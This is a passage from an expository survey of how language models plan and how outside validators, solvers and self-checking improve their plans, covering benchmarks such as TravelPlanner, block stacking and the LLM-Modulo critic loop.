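| The plan cannot be executed, or breaks a safety rule | Pick up B, put it on A |
| The plan can be executed but misses the goal | Lift A off B, put A on the table |
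| The plan is valid | Lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, put it on A |

The plan in the first row needs repair, while the plan in the second row is correct so far and only needs more steps. Xu and colleagues therefore send the model feedback when a step fails and let it continue when its draft is merely incomplete. They label the first verdict "unsafe", but in their standard tests this mostly meant that an action was impossible.

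A valid plan can still be inefficient. Suppose block C is on B, B is on A, and D is on the table, and the goal is the same tower with D on top. Picking up D and putting it on C takes two actions. A robot could also unstack the tower onto the table and rebuild it with D on top, which takes ten. VAL accepts both plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measure the difference by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the proposed one, so the longer plan here scores 0.2.

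Models do use the longer method. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 360 new tasks and counted a task as solved by any plan that VAL accepted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. On block-stacking tasks, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table before building the required towers. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 frequently found the shortest possible plans on such tasks.

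The same distinction applies to the Apple study. Its prompt for a block-stacking puzzle required the fewest possible moves, but according to Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, its simulator checked only whether the plan worked. A model that followed the instructions would have been solving a harder problem than the one it was scored on.

A plan's length is easy to count. It is harder to check whether the plan is sensible, because that can depend on things the domain model omits, such as how tiring the plan is to carry out or whether it leaves the kitchen in a mess.

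### Hard rules and soft preferences

Planners handle some of these wishes by separating *hard constraints*, which a plan must never break, from *soft constraints*, which it should respect as far as possible. On a family trip to Venice, "the children wear flotation devices in the water" is a hard constraint and "keep a relaxing pace" is a soft one. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning assistant that checks the two kinds in different ways.

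Users write their rules in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. A language model translates the hard rules into *linear temporal logic*, which can express when something has to be true. Its operator G means "in every state", F means "at some point", and U means "until". The flotation rule could become

G(swimming → flotation_device_on).

The assistant translates the formula back into ordinary language so the user can approve or delete it. Another model then writes three plans and converts each one into a sequence of formal states. A *model checker*, a program that tests whether every possible run of a formal system obeys a rule, checks these states and lists the rules the plan breaks. For soft constraints, a language model reads the plan, gives it one to five stars and explains the rating.

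This division suits the two kinds of rule. "Relaxing" has no clear formal definition, and a user can tolerate an occasional misjudgement about it. But the model checker tests only the rules that users thought to write down, and it tests their translations, which can be wrong. In one case, the rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking should have become F(cooking_active & snack_given). The translator wrote F(snack_given), so a plan that serves the snack after cooking ends would pass.

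Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translating 36 rules and 97.4% for translating three plans. These figures measure how similar the text was to a translation written by the researchers, not how many translations had the right meaning. Leaving out a negation sign barely changes the score, even though it reverses the rule. A translation can also lose points for giving the right action a long-winded name, which may do no harm.

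Twelve people tried the system and rated it more useful and satisfying than a version without either kind of constraint. They also needed fewer rounds of corrections. But half were frustrated when it misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called a repeated miss "a deal breaker". Another participant wondered how a plan that broke hard rules could get five stars. This probably happened because the stars cover only the soft constraints. The interface also puts the plan with the fewest hard violations first, so the top plan may still break a rule that the user called non-negotiable.

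In a second study, six professionals, including an accountant and a construction superintendent, relied much more on hard constraints. Their work depends on budgets, deadlines and regulations, and several of them left the soft constraints blank. The samples are small, but the preference makes sense, because a plan that exceeds its budget is no use even if it is highly rated.

### When no plan exists

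A validator can show that a particular plan fails, but showing that a task has no solution requires ruling out every possible plan.

Validating a plan is much easier than deciding whether one exists. Validation goes through the plan once, so a plan twice as long takes roughly twice as much work. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) calls deciding whether a plan exists the *plan existence problem*, and *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that it is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS and several richer formalisms. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them.

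It is hard to tell whether a plan exists partly because a task can have so many states. If 50 facts can each be true or false, there can be more than a quadrillion combinations. A search can settle the question by trying every action from the starting state, then every action from each new state, until it finds no new states. If it never reaches the goal, no plan exists. This works for small tasks, but larger ones can have far more states than a computer can search.

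The contrast between finding a plan and checking one is about the worst case, and some tasks don't fit it. Finding some plan for stacking blocks is easy, because taking everything apart first always works, although finding a shortest plan is much harder. Checking can also take a long time if the plan is enormous. Moving 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) mentions another planning domain in which even the shortest plans can be exponentially long.

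The difference between a failed plan and an impossible task was central to the dispute over the Apple study, in which Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as puzzles grew. Their river-crossing puzzles with more than three pairs used a boat that held three people. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot all cross in such a boat, yet the study counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. The simulator correctly rejected these plans, but the study was wrong to treat the rejections as evidence about the models' reasoning.

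Lawsen also wrote that the models had scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gave no figures on how often the models recognised this. A model that explained why no plan existed would have received the same score as one that insisted on an impossible plan.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. With *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people, a solution exists if *k* is at least 4 or if *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1, so a boat for two can get at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed both limits.

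Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back without any actor leaving their own agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs but a boat for three, which can't carry two pairs at once.

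In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that their models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings. That is a fair point about the models they tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any of the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time failed on such small puzzles.

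### Can models tell that a task is impossible?

Several studies have since tested this directly. An earlier one, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), made 100 block-stacking tasks impossible by adding one requirement to each goal, much like asking for A on B and B on A together. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 27% of these tasks as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan for the rest. Masud and colleagues made some of their problems impossible by changing a single detail, such as having an exam gate close at 8:30 instead of 8:45, so that the student can't get there in time.

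A model can also make the opposite mistake of calling a solvable task impossible, so the table shows both rates. In the disguised tasks, random strings replace the names of the actions and facts. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model and test | Impossible tasks recognised (%) | Solvable tasks called impossible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, blocks | 27 | 0 |
| o1-preview, disguised blocks | 16 | 11.5 |
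| Qwen3.5-27B without thinking, BANGLAPLAN | 64.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with thinking, BANGLAPLAN | 90.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, BANGLAPLAN | 99.6 | 0.8 |

The third row shows why a high recognition rate can mislead. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-27B called about 470 of the 1,000 problems impossible, but only 35% of those really were. Of the problems GPT-6.1 Sol called impossible, 98% were. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested made the opposite error. They recognised impossible tasks in only 8.9% of attempts, and they called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

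Models notice some causes of impossibility more easily than others. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. To make a maze unsolvable, they blocked a junction that every route had to pass through, then confirmed by exhaustive search that no route remained. Google's Gemini 3 recognised 91% of the harder blocked mazes as unsolvable, but only 21.2% of competition mathematics problems with a hidden contradiction. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) finds that models notice openly conflicting constraints far more readily than missing information, which they tend to fill in with guesses.

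When a model says that a task is impossible, there is no plan for a validator to simulate. To check the claim, the user needs an exhaustive search, a formal proof or an argument that covers every plan. In the exam example, the shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so no plan can get the student there before 8:35, five minutes after the gate closes.

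## The case for letting models propose plans and outside validators decide

A language model can write any number of plans but can't guarantee that they work. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design called *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model writes a plan and outside verifiers test it. The verifiers can reject a bad plan but can't write a better one, so the system sends failures back to the model as a new prompt and releases only plans that pass.

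They based the design on the strong claim that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. In their view, a model works by *approximate retrieval*, recalling and adapting material that resembles its training data. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. In one set of 600 block-stacking tasks, GPT-4 solved 210, but it solved only 1 when the actions and facts were given misleading names. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which ignores what the names mean.

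Kambhampati and colleagues also explain why models can seem better at planning than they are. A model can list what goes into a wedding, which is often all that someone asking for a "wedding plan" wants. But a plan that people can carry out must also order the steps so that none interferes with another. When the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered, the models' plans worked more often.

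### The loop

LLM-Modulo calls its verifiers *critics*, and each critic tests one aspect of a plan.

1. **Propose.** The model reads the task and writes a candidate plan.
2. **Reformat.** The model converts the plan into the form that each critic can read, such as a timeline or a list of formal actions.
3. **Test.** Hard critics check correctness. One might be VAL, and another a short program that adds up the costs. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
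4. **Send back.** If a critic objects, a controller program combines the objections into a new prompt. The prompt can say only "try again", name one fault, list all the faults or suggest a repair.
5. **Release.** The system returns the plan once every hard critic accepts it. If that hasn't happened after a set number of rounds, it returns nothing.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to plan a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. It chose a room whose minimum stay was longer than the visit, and the third day's breakfast was either missing from the plan or not in the data. The critics caught both mistakes, and the controller sent them back to the model with the original request and the faulty plan.

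The model can also help users fill gaps in a request and help experts write the domain model and the critics. The experts check this work once per domain and take no part in the loop of drafting and checking plans. Kambhampati and colleagues leave them out because reviewing every draft would take too much time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be steering the model to the answer without noticing.

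If the hard critics are sound, the system never releases a wrong plan, but it can only find plans that the model proposes. In early tests with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of parcel-delivery tasks, but only about 10% of block-stacking tasks with disguised names. VAL worked just as well on the disguised tasks, but the model rarely wrote a valid plan for them.

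### Planning a trip

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic test, with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. A database of nearly four million entries supplies the flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and rooms. For each request, a person wrote an itinerary that meets every constraint, so a solution always exists. The researchers also used that itinerary's cost to set a budget that wasn't too generous.

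| Kind of constraint | What the itinerary must do |
|---|---|
| Common sense (8) | Use only places and connections in the database; leave out no key information; keep each day's activities in that day's city; follow a reasonable route; repeat no restaurant; repeat no attraction; avoid conflicting transport, such as flying on a trip that also uses one's own car; respect minimum stays |
| The user's request (5) | Keep to the budget, the room rules (such as no pets), the room type, the cuisine and the transport preferences |

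An itinerary passes only if it meets every constraint that applies. GPT-4 produced a passing itinerary for 0.6% of requests when it had to look up the information as well as plan the trip. Later tests mostly used an easier version that includes the relevant information in the prompt.

Three studies ran LLM-Modulo on the same 180 requests from this easier version, with up to ten rounds. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, 2024) tested the first two models in the table. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, 2024) tested the next three, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's two early reasoning models.

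| Requests solved (%) | One try | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| o1-mini | 1.7 | 41.1 |
| o1-preview | 10.0 | 65.0 |

Small improvements on single constraints can add up to a large gain because an itinerary has to meet all of them. With GPT-4-Turbo, the loop raised the share of common-sense constraints met from 84.9% to 89.2%, and the share of itineraries that met all eight from 25.6% to 40.6%. If the constraints failed independently, the expected shares of itineraries meeting all eight would be similar, at 0.849⁸ = 27% and 0.892⁸ = 40%.

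The critics in these studies were the benchmark's own scoring programs, so every itinerary the system released was correct by the benchmark's rules. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a user would get 45 correct itineraries for the 180 requests and no incorrect ones. Without the loop, the user would get up to 180 itineraries, of which 8 were correct, with no indication of which ones.

Someone has to write the critics. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write several of them, including the checks on budget, cuisine and repeated restaurants. After small corrections, such as syntax fixes, these worked as well as the benchmark's own.

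Some of the gain came from having ten attempts instead of one, but the feedback helped too. In the later study, Gundawar and colleagues varied the feedback to GPT-4o-mini on a task about finding meeting times. The model did worse when told only that a time didn't work than when given the full list of clashes, but naming just the first clash worked about as well as the full list. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o improved from 21.1% to 36.1% when the controller also deleted rooms that the critics had ruled out, so that the model couldn't choose them again.

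The loop also helped reasoning models solve many more problems. On 110 block-stacking tasks that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 26 on its own and 108 with up to seven rounds of feedback. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a grid, its success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The travel requests cost $68 without the loop and $432 with it, but the cost per correct itinerary only changed from about $3.80 to $3.70.

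A cheap model with a verifier can outperform a more expensive model without one. On the meeting-time task, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds for a total of $2.48, while o1-mini reached 94% in one try for $2.70.

### Letting a solver build the itinerary

In the solver systems described earlier, such as Logic-LM, the model only translates the question. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to travel planning. The model turns the request into a list of steps and then into code, which passes the constraints to the solver Z3, and Z3 builds the itinerary.

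Suppose someone wants to visit two cities in five days, numbered 0 to 4. The trip has three journeys, on days *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the code states that

*t*₀ = 0, *t*₂ = 4 and *t*₀ < *t*₁ < *t*₂.

The model can leave the day of the middle journey to the solver, which can choose day 1, 2 or 3, whichever fits the flights, rooms and budget.

With Claude 3 Opus as the translator, the system solved 93.3% of the 180 requests and 93.9% of another 1,000. LLM-Modulo solved only 65%, even with a reasoning model. The task suits a solver well because, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, TravelPlanner is really about scheduling. The length of the trip is fixed and the system fills in the slots, whereas a planner for stacking blocks doesn't know in advance how many actions it needs.

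When a request is impossible, a solver such as Z3 can also return a set of conflicting constraints, which the model uses to suggest a change. In one case, the solver flagged the first flight as invalid. The model found that there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford and proposed another destination.

Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips, with simulated users who either refused to change one thing, such as the budget, or agreed to everything. Within 20 rounds, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of cases on average. A version without the solver did so in 25.2%, but it had only one round of suggestions.

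The solver's guarantee covers only the constraints the model wrote down. With a weaker translator, Mistral Large, the system delivered itineraries for 72.2% of the 180 requests, and 7.7% of those itineraries broke one of the benchmark's rules. LLM-Modulo would have rejected those faulty itineraries, because its critics applied the benchmark's rules. The two designs can also work together, with the solver building the itinerary and separate critics checking it.

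Kambhampati and colleagues object that using the model only as a translator leaves much of its knowledge unused and limits users to problems that a solver can represent and search. Outside critics are easier to combine. One can check the budget, another can simulate a machine, and a third can judge whether the pace is relaxing, while a solver would need all of this in one formal problem. The solver's search can also take too long, though Z3 exceeded its 30-minute limit on only 1.3% of the travel requests. People also had to write detailed examples to show the model how to translate, and rewording those instructions lowered GPT-4's result from 93.3% to 86.7%.

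### Can models plan after all?

The claim that language models can't plan was already weakening in late 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues, several of whom worked on LLM-Modulo, found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard block-stacking tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They described it as an approximate reasoner, not just an approximate retriever, and as a better but still fallible source of plans. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (February 2026) still described models' planning abilities as contested.

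The 2026 results of Corrêa and colleagues are much harder to reconcile with the claim. The team generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while each conventional planner had 30 minutes per task. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all meaningful names.

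| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Standard | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Recognising familiar puzzles can't explain most of Gemini's success on the disguised tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the domains from their structure, including Sokoban and block stacking. But it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains when they were disguised, down from 104 to 97, and also seven fewer in the four it never identified, down from 141 to 134.

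The lead over conventional planners is less clear. Gemini won 44 to 23 at a sandwich-making task but lost 16 to 31 to Scorpion Maidu at coordinating planetary rovers. Choosing the best of the three conventional planners for each domain, with hindsight, would have solved 253 tasks. The conventional planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

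Still, a system that solves 231 disguised competition tasks can plan in any ordinary sense. Part of the original argument was that a model can't be reasoning because it spends the same time on each word however hard the problem is. That argument is weak when applied to models that write long reasoning before they answer, and Gemini wrote considerably more of it on the disguised tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless ran every plan through VAL, because there is no guarantee that a language model's plans are valid or that it will find a plan when one exists. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 standard tasks. In one domain, about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, it solved all 45 tasks, so VAL only confirmed its plans. In Sokoban it solved 15 of 45, so a user who trusted every answer would be wrong most of the time. Checking a plan with VAL also takes very little computation compared with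 generating it.

The case for an outside validator therefore no longer depends on the claim that originally motivated it. More elaborate prompting doesn't seem to be a substitute for a validator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six prompting strategies on four older models and found no clear gain over simply asking for a plan, although the more elaborate strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens. When the models acted step by step, adding a memory of past failures or a model-based critic didn't help either.

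The case for LLM-Modulo is weaker when a conventional planner is available. VAL needs a formal domain model, and a planner can usually work from the same one. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 standard block-stacking tasks in an average of 0.12 seconds each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner can be far more efficient where it applies. Their design makes more sense when people can write checks for a plan but have no program that can search for one.

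### Using the validator as a training reward

Training a model to copy example plans penalises it for writing a different plan that works equally well. A validator avoids this by rewarding any plan that reaches the goal. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, using Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and 40,000 tasks from ten domains.

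The model was first trained to copy plans for one pass through the data. It then wrote several plans for each task, and VAL's report determined the reward.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid | +1 |
| Every step is possible, but the plan misses the goal | +0.1 |
| A step is impossible when its turn comes | −0.1 |
| The plan is malformed or fails in some other way | 0 |

The share of valid plans rose from 51.9% to 80.1% within half a pass. On new tasks from the same ten domains, the final model reached 78.1%, compared with 82.9% for a model that had copied plans for three passes. Training with VAL took fewer passes but no less time, because the model had to write and test several plans for each task.

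Neither method taught the model to plan in new domains. Every version scored 0% on 500 tasks from two domains absent from the training data. The models wrote well-formed plans and seldom attempted an impossible action, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The reward scores a plan that has only possible steps but misses the goal higher than one with an impossible step. This can't be the main cause of the failures, because the models trained only to copy plans failed in the same way.

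So a reliable reward doesn't ensure that a model learns a general skill. This model had only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on only ten domains, so the result doesn't show that larger models would fail too. Gemini's results on disguised tasks suggest that some larger models can do much better.

### Checking plans while the model is still reasoning

LLM-Modulo runs its checks only after the model has given a complete answer. By then, a reasoning model may have found a valid plan and discarded it. SafeInferCom, the robot-planning system by Xu and colleagues, looks for plans before the answer is complete.

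The system detects words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning. At up to 20 of these points, it pauses the model and saves its state. In a separate branch, it prompts the same model to write out the plan implied by the reasoning so far, and VAL checks that plan. If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it. Otherwise the model continues reasoning, and the system adds VAL's error report to that reasoning only if a step failed. If the same error appears in three checks in a row, the system prompts the model to rethink its whole approach.

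The plan the model writes sometimes differs from its intended plan. The two agreed in 87.5% of 128 hand-checked examples. A mismatch can lead to misplaced feedback, but it can't make the system stop with an invalid plan, because the system returns exactly the plan that VAL has checked.

Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 tasks in five domains. They compared SafeInferCom with ordinary refinement, in which VAL checks only finished plans and the model gets up to three rounds.

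| Tasks solved (%) | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary refinement | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both together | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Checking early wasn't clearly better than checking at the end. The middle-sized model did better with ordinary refinement, though it also used more tokens. Combining the two worked best for all three models and used fewer tokens than refinement alone. With the largest model, the combination also took less time on average than a single unchecked attempt (116 seconds versus 132).

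Most of the benefit came from correcting errors. On their own, the models revised only about a third of their faulty drafts. They also overwrote valid plans, but mostly in one domain. In 84.4% of the largest model's failures at directing an elevator, it had already written a valid plan. These failures account for 27 of the 29 such cases across all five domains. Stopping at the first valid plan, without feedback, raised the largest model's overall success rate from 82.8% to 88.6% and the middle-sized model's from 54.8% to 60.0%.

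Fast Downward solved all 500 of these tasks, so they don't show that a language model is needed. VirtualHome, a simulated household, is a better case for using one. Xu and colleagues had a program to check plans there but no ready-made planner to write them. The middle-sized model solved 20% of the VirtualHome tasks in one try, 59% with SafeInferCom and 69% with both methods together. The combination used more than six times as many tokens as a single try.

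## Is checking easier than solving for a language model?

The argument for self-verification relies on an idea from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. For many problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even though nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A standard example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to colour 50 points, but checking one takes a single pass through the links.

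This argument shows that a short checking procedure exists, but not that a language model follows it when asked whether a colouring is correct. Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that the complexity of a task should hardly matter for a model that works by approximate retrieval. A milder objection, which doesn't depend on how models work, is that errors accumulate over a long plan. If a model checks a 50-step plan one step at a time and wrongly objects to 1% of the good steps, it will reject 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of the correct plans, assuming the errors are independent.

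*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking is also easier for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. It treats reasoning as a path through a network of intermediate conclusions. To solve a problem, the model has to find a path from the question to the answer while keeping a long series of deductions consistent, whereas checking a solution only requires confirming each step of an existing path. This assumes that the solution shows its steps and that the model judges single steps reliably. If the model sees only a final answer, it may have to solve the problem again.

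The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational tasks from factual and aesthetic ones. No calculation confirms that Paris is the capital of France, so if checking such a fact is easier than producing it, there must be another reason, such as recognition being easier than recall.

### Early tests

The first careful tests found that self-checking lowered accuracy. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again with the review in the prompt. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on GSM8K, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after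 one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards another option.

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction using systems that relied on the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. The key prevents the model from revising a correct answer, and each answer marked wrong eliminates one of the options.

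Huang and colleagues found simpler explanations for other gains. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. An earlier study of a writing task had given the model fuller instructions for reviewing its text than for writing it. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1%.

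These experiments combine judging with rewriting, so they can't show which of the two went wrong. Stechly and colleagues separated them by testing GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains under three conditions. In the first, GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In the second, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4 as the judge and also named the first error. In the third, they gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the question until the sound verifier accepted an answer.

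| Problems solved (%) | One try | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound verifier with feedback | Sound verifier, up to 15 fresh tries | Sound verifier, up to 25 fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Colouring a network | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-criticism helped only with ordinary block stacking. In the other domains, the model would have done better by submitting its first answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of feedback loops comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This fits three of the domains but not ordinary block stacking, where the loop solved 60% of the tasks when the verifier only marked a plan as wrong and 87% when it identified the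 first error. These results were later used to argue for LLM-Modulo, in which outside critics decide whether an answer is correct.

### What GPT-4's verdicts were worth

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier. Putting these rates into the precision formula and subtracting one-try accuracy gives Lu and colleagues' verifier gain for a system that keeps sampling until GPT-4 accepts an answer.

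| % | False acceptance | False rejection | One-try accuracy | Precision after filtering | Verifier gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 5 | 29 | +24 |
| Colouring a network | 6.5 | 95.8 | 16 | 11 | −5 |
| Stacking blocks | 18.6 | 15.5 | 40 | 75 | +35 |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 0.5 | 97.1 | 4 | 19 | +15 |

For block stacking, the calculation is

0.40 × 0.845 / (0.40 × 0.845 + 0.60 × 0.186) = 0.75.

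The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. On network colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct answers (5 of 118) and 6.5% of the wrong ones (25 of 382). It accepted too few to show that its approval made an answer less likely to be correct, but its approval clearly wasn't a useful sign of correctness. The gain on disguised blocks is based on only five accepted plans, and a system that relied on those verdicts would need about 167 plans, on average, before GPT-4 accepted one.

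Graph colouring is a textbook example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, yet GPT-4's verdicts were least useful there. In its criticisms, it mentioned links that didn't exist and got the colours of points wrong. In the number puzzle, it sometimes did the check correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. When Stechly and colleagues showed it expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

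The 75% for block stacking is the share of accepted plans that would be valid, which isn't the same as the share of tasks solved. Even with a sound verifier and 25 tries, GPT-4 solved only 72% of the tasks, because on some of them it rarely or never wrote a valid plan. The formula pools all tasks, as if they were equally hard. (There is also an inconsistency in the published figures. The paper gives GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier of block-stacking plans as 71.8%, but its counts of false acceptances and false rejections imply 82.4%.)

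The actual self-criticism loop did much worse than these precisions suggest. It solved 3% of the number puzzles, although filtering should have produced answers that were right 29% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts on this puzzle were informative, so the low score probably came from its written criticisms, which often proposed wrong answers and went into the prompt for the next attempt.

### Telling the model how to check

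Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later tried to make the model carry out the short procedure that the complexity argument relies on. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the formal description of the blocks domain and instructed it to run what amounts to VAL's test in words. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. If it found a fault, it wrote a new plan, and it could see its earlier plans and criticisms when doing so. This continued for up to ten rounds. On the standard block-stacking tasks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model saw eight worked examples of checks and took a vote over five checks of each plan. The same loop reached 91.5% when VAL supplied the verdicts. On a disguised version of the tasks, self-criticism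 raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with VAL (37.3%).

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the checking prompt, using 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks and no worked examples of checks.

| Content of the checking prompt | First plan correct (%) | Correct after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description and the three instructions | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| The three instructions, without the description | 56.0 | 74.4 |
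| "Verify each action" | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| A general request to verify the plan by chain of thought | 56.1 | 57.5 |

Self-checking produced almost no gain when the model was asked only to verify the plan, but a gain of nearly 24 points when it was given a detailed procedure. This answers much of the objection that the complexity argument doesn't apply to language models. A short checking procedure can help a model that carries it out, but this model apparently didn't carry one out when given only the general request.

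Besides changing the prompt, Bohnet and colleagues used a newer model than the earlier GPT-4 tests and showed it 16 solved tasks before asking for a plan. Their method also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5%, but it didn't help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, on block stacking. Most of the remaining checking mistakes were false acceptances.

Anyone who has the formal description of tasks like these can run VAL, which does the same check without mistakes. The method is more interesting for holiday plans or meeting schedules, where people can explain in words how to check each step but may not have a formal model. Bohnet and colleagues cite such tasks as motivation but tested only formal ones.

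### Does the advantage grow with the model?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for a general pattern across model sizes. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge every answer, and kept the ones it rated highly. They call the resulting change in accuracy the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering.

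With yes-or-no verdicts, this is essentially the verifier gain. They also defined a *relative gap*, which divides the change on each question by the room for improvement:

relative gap = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Song and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason at length.

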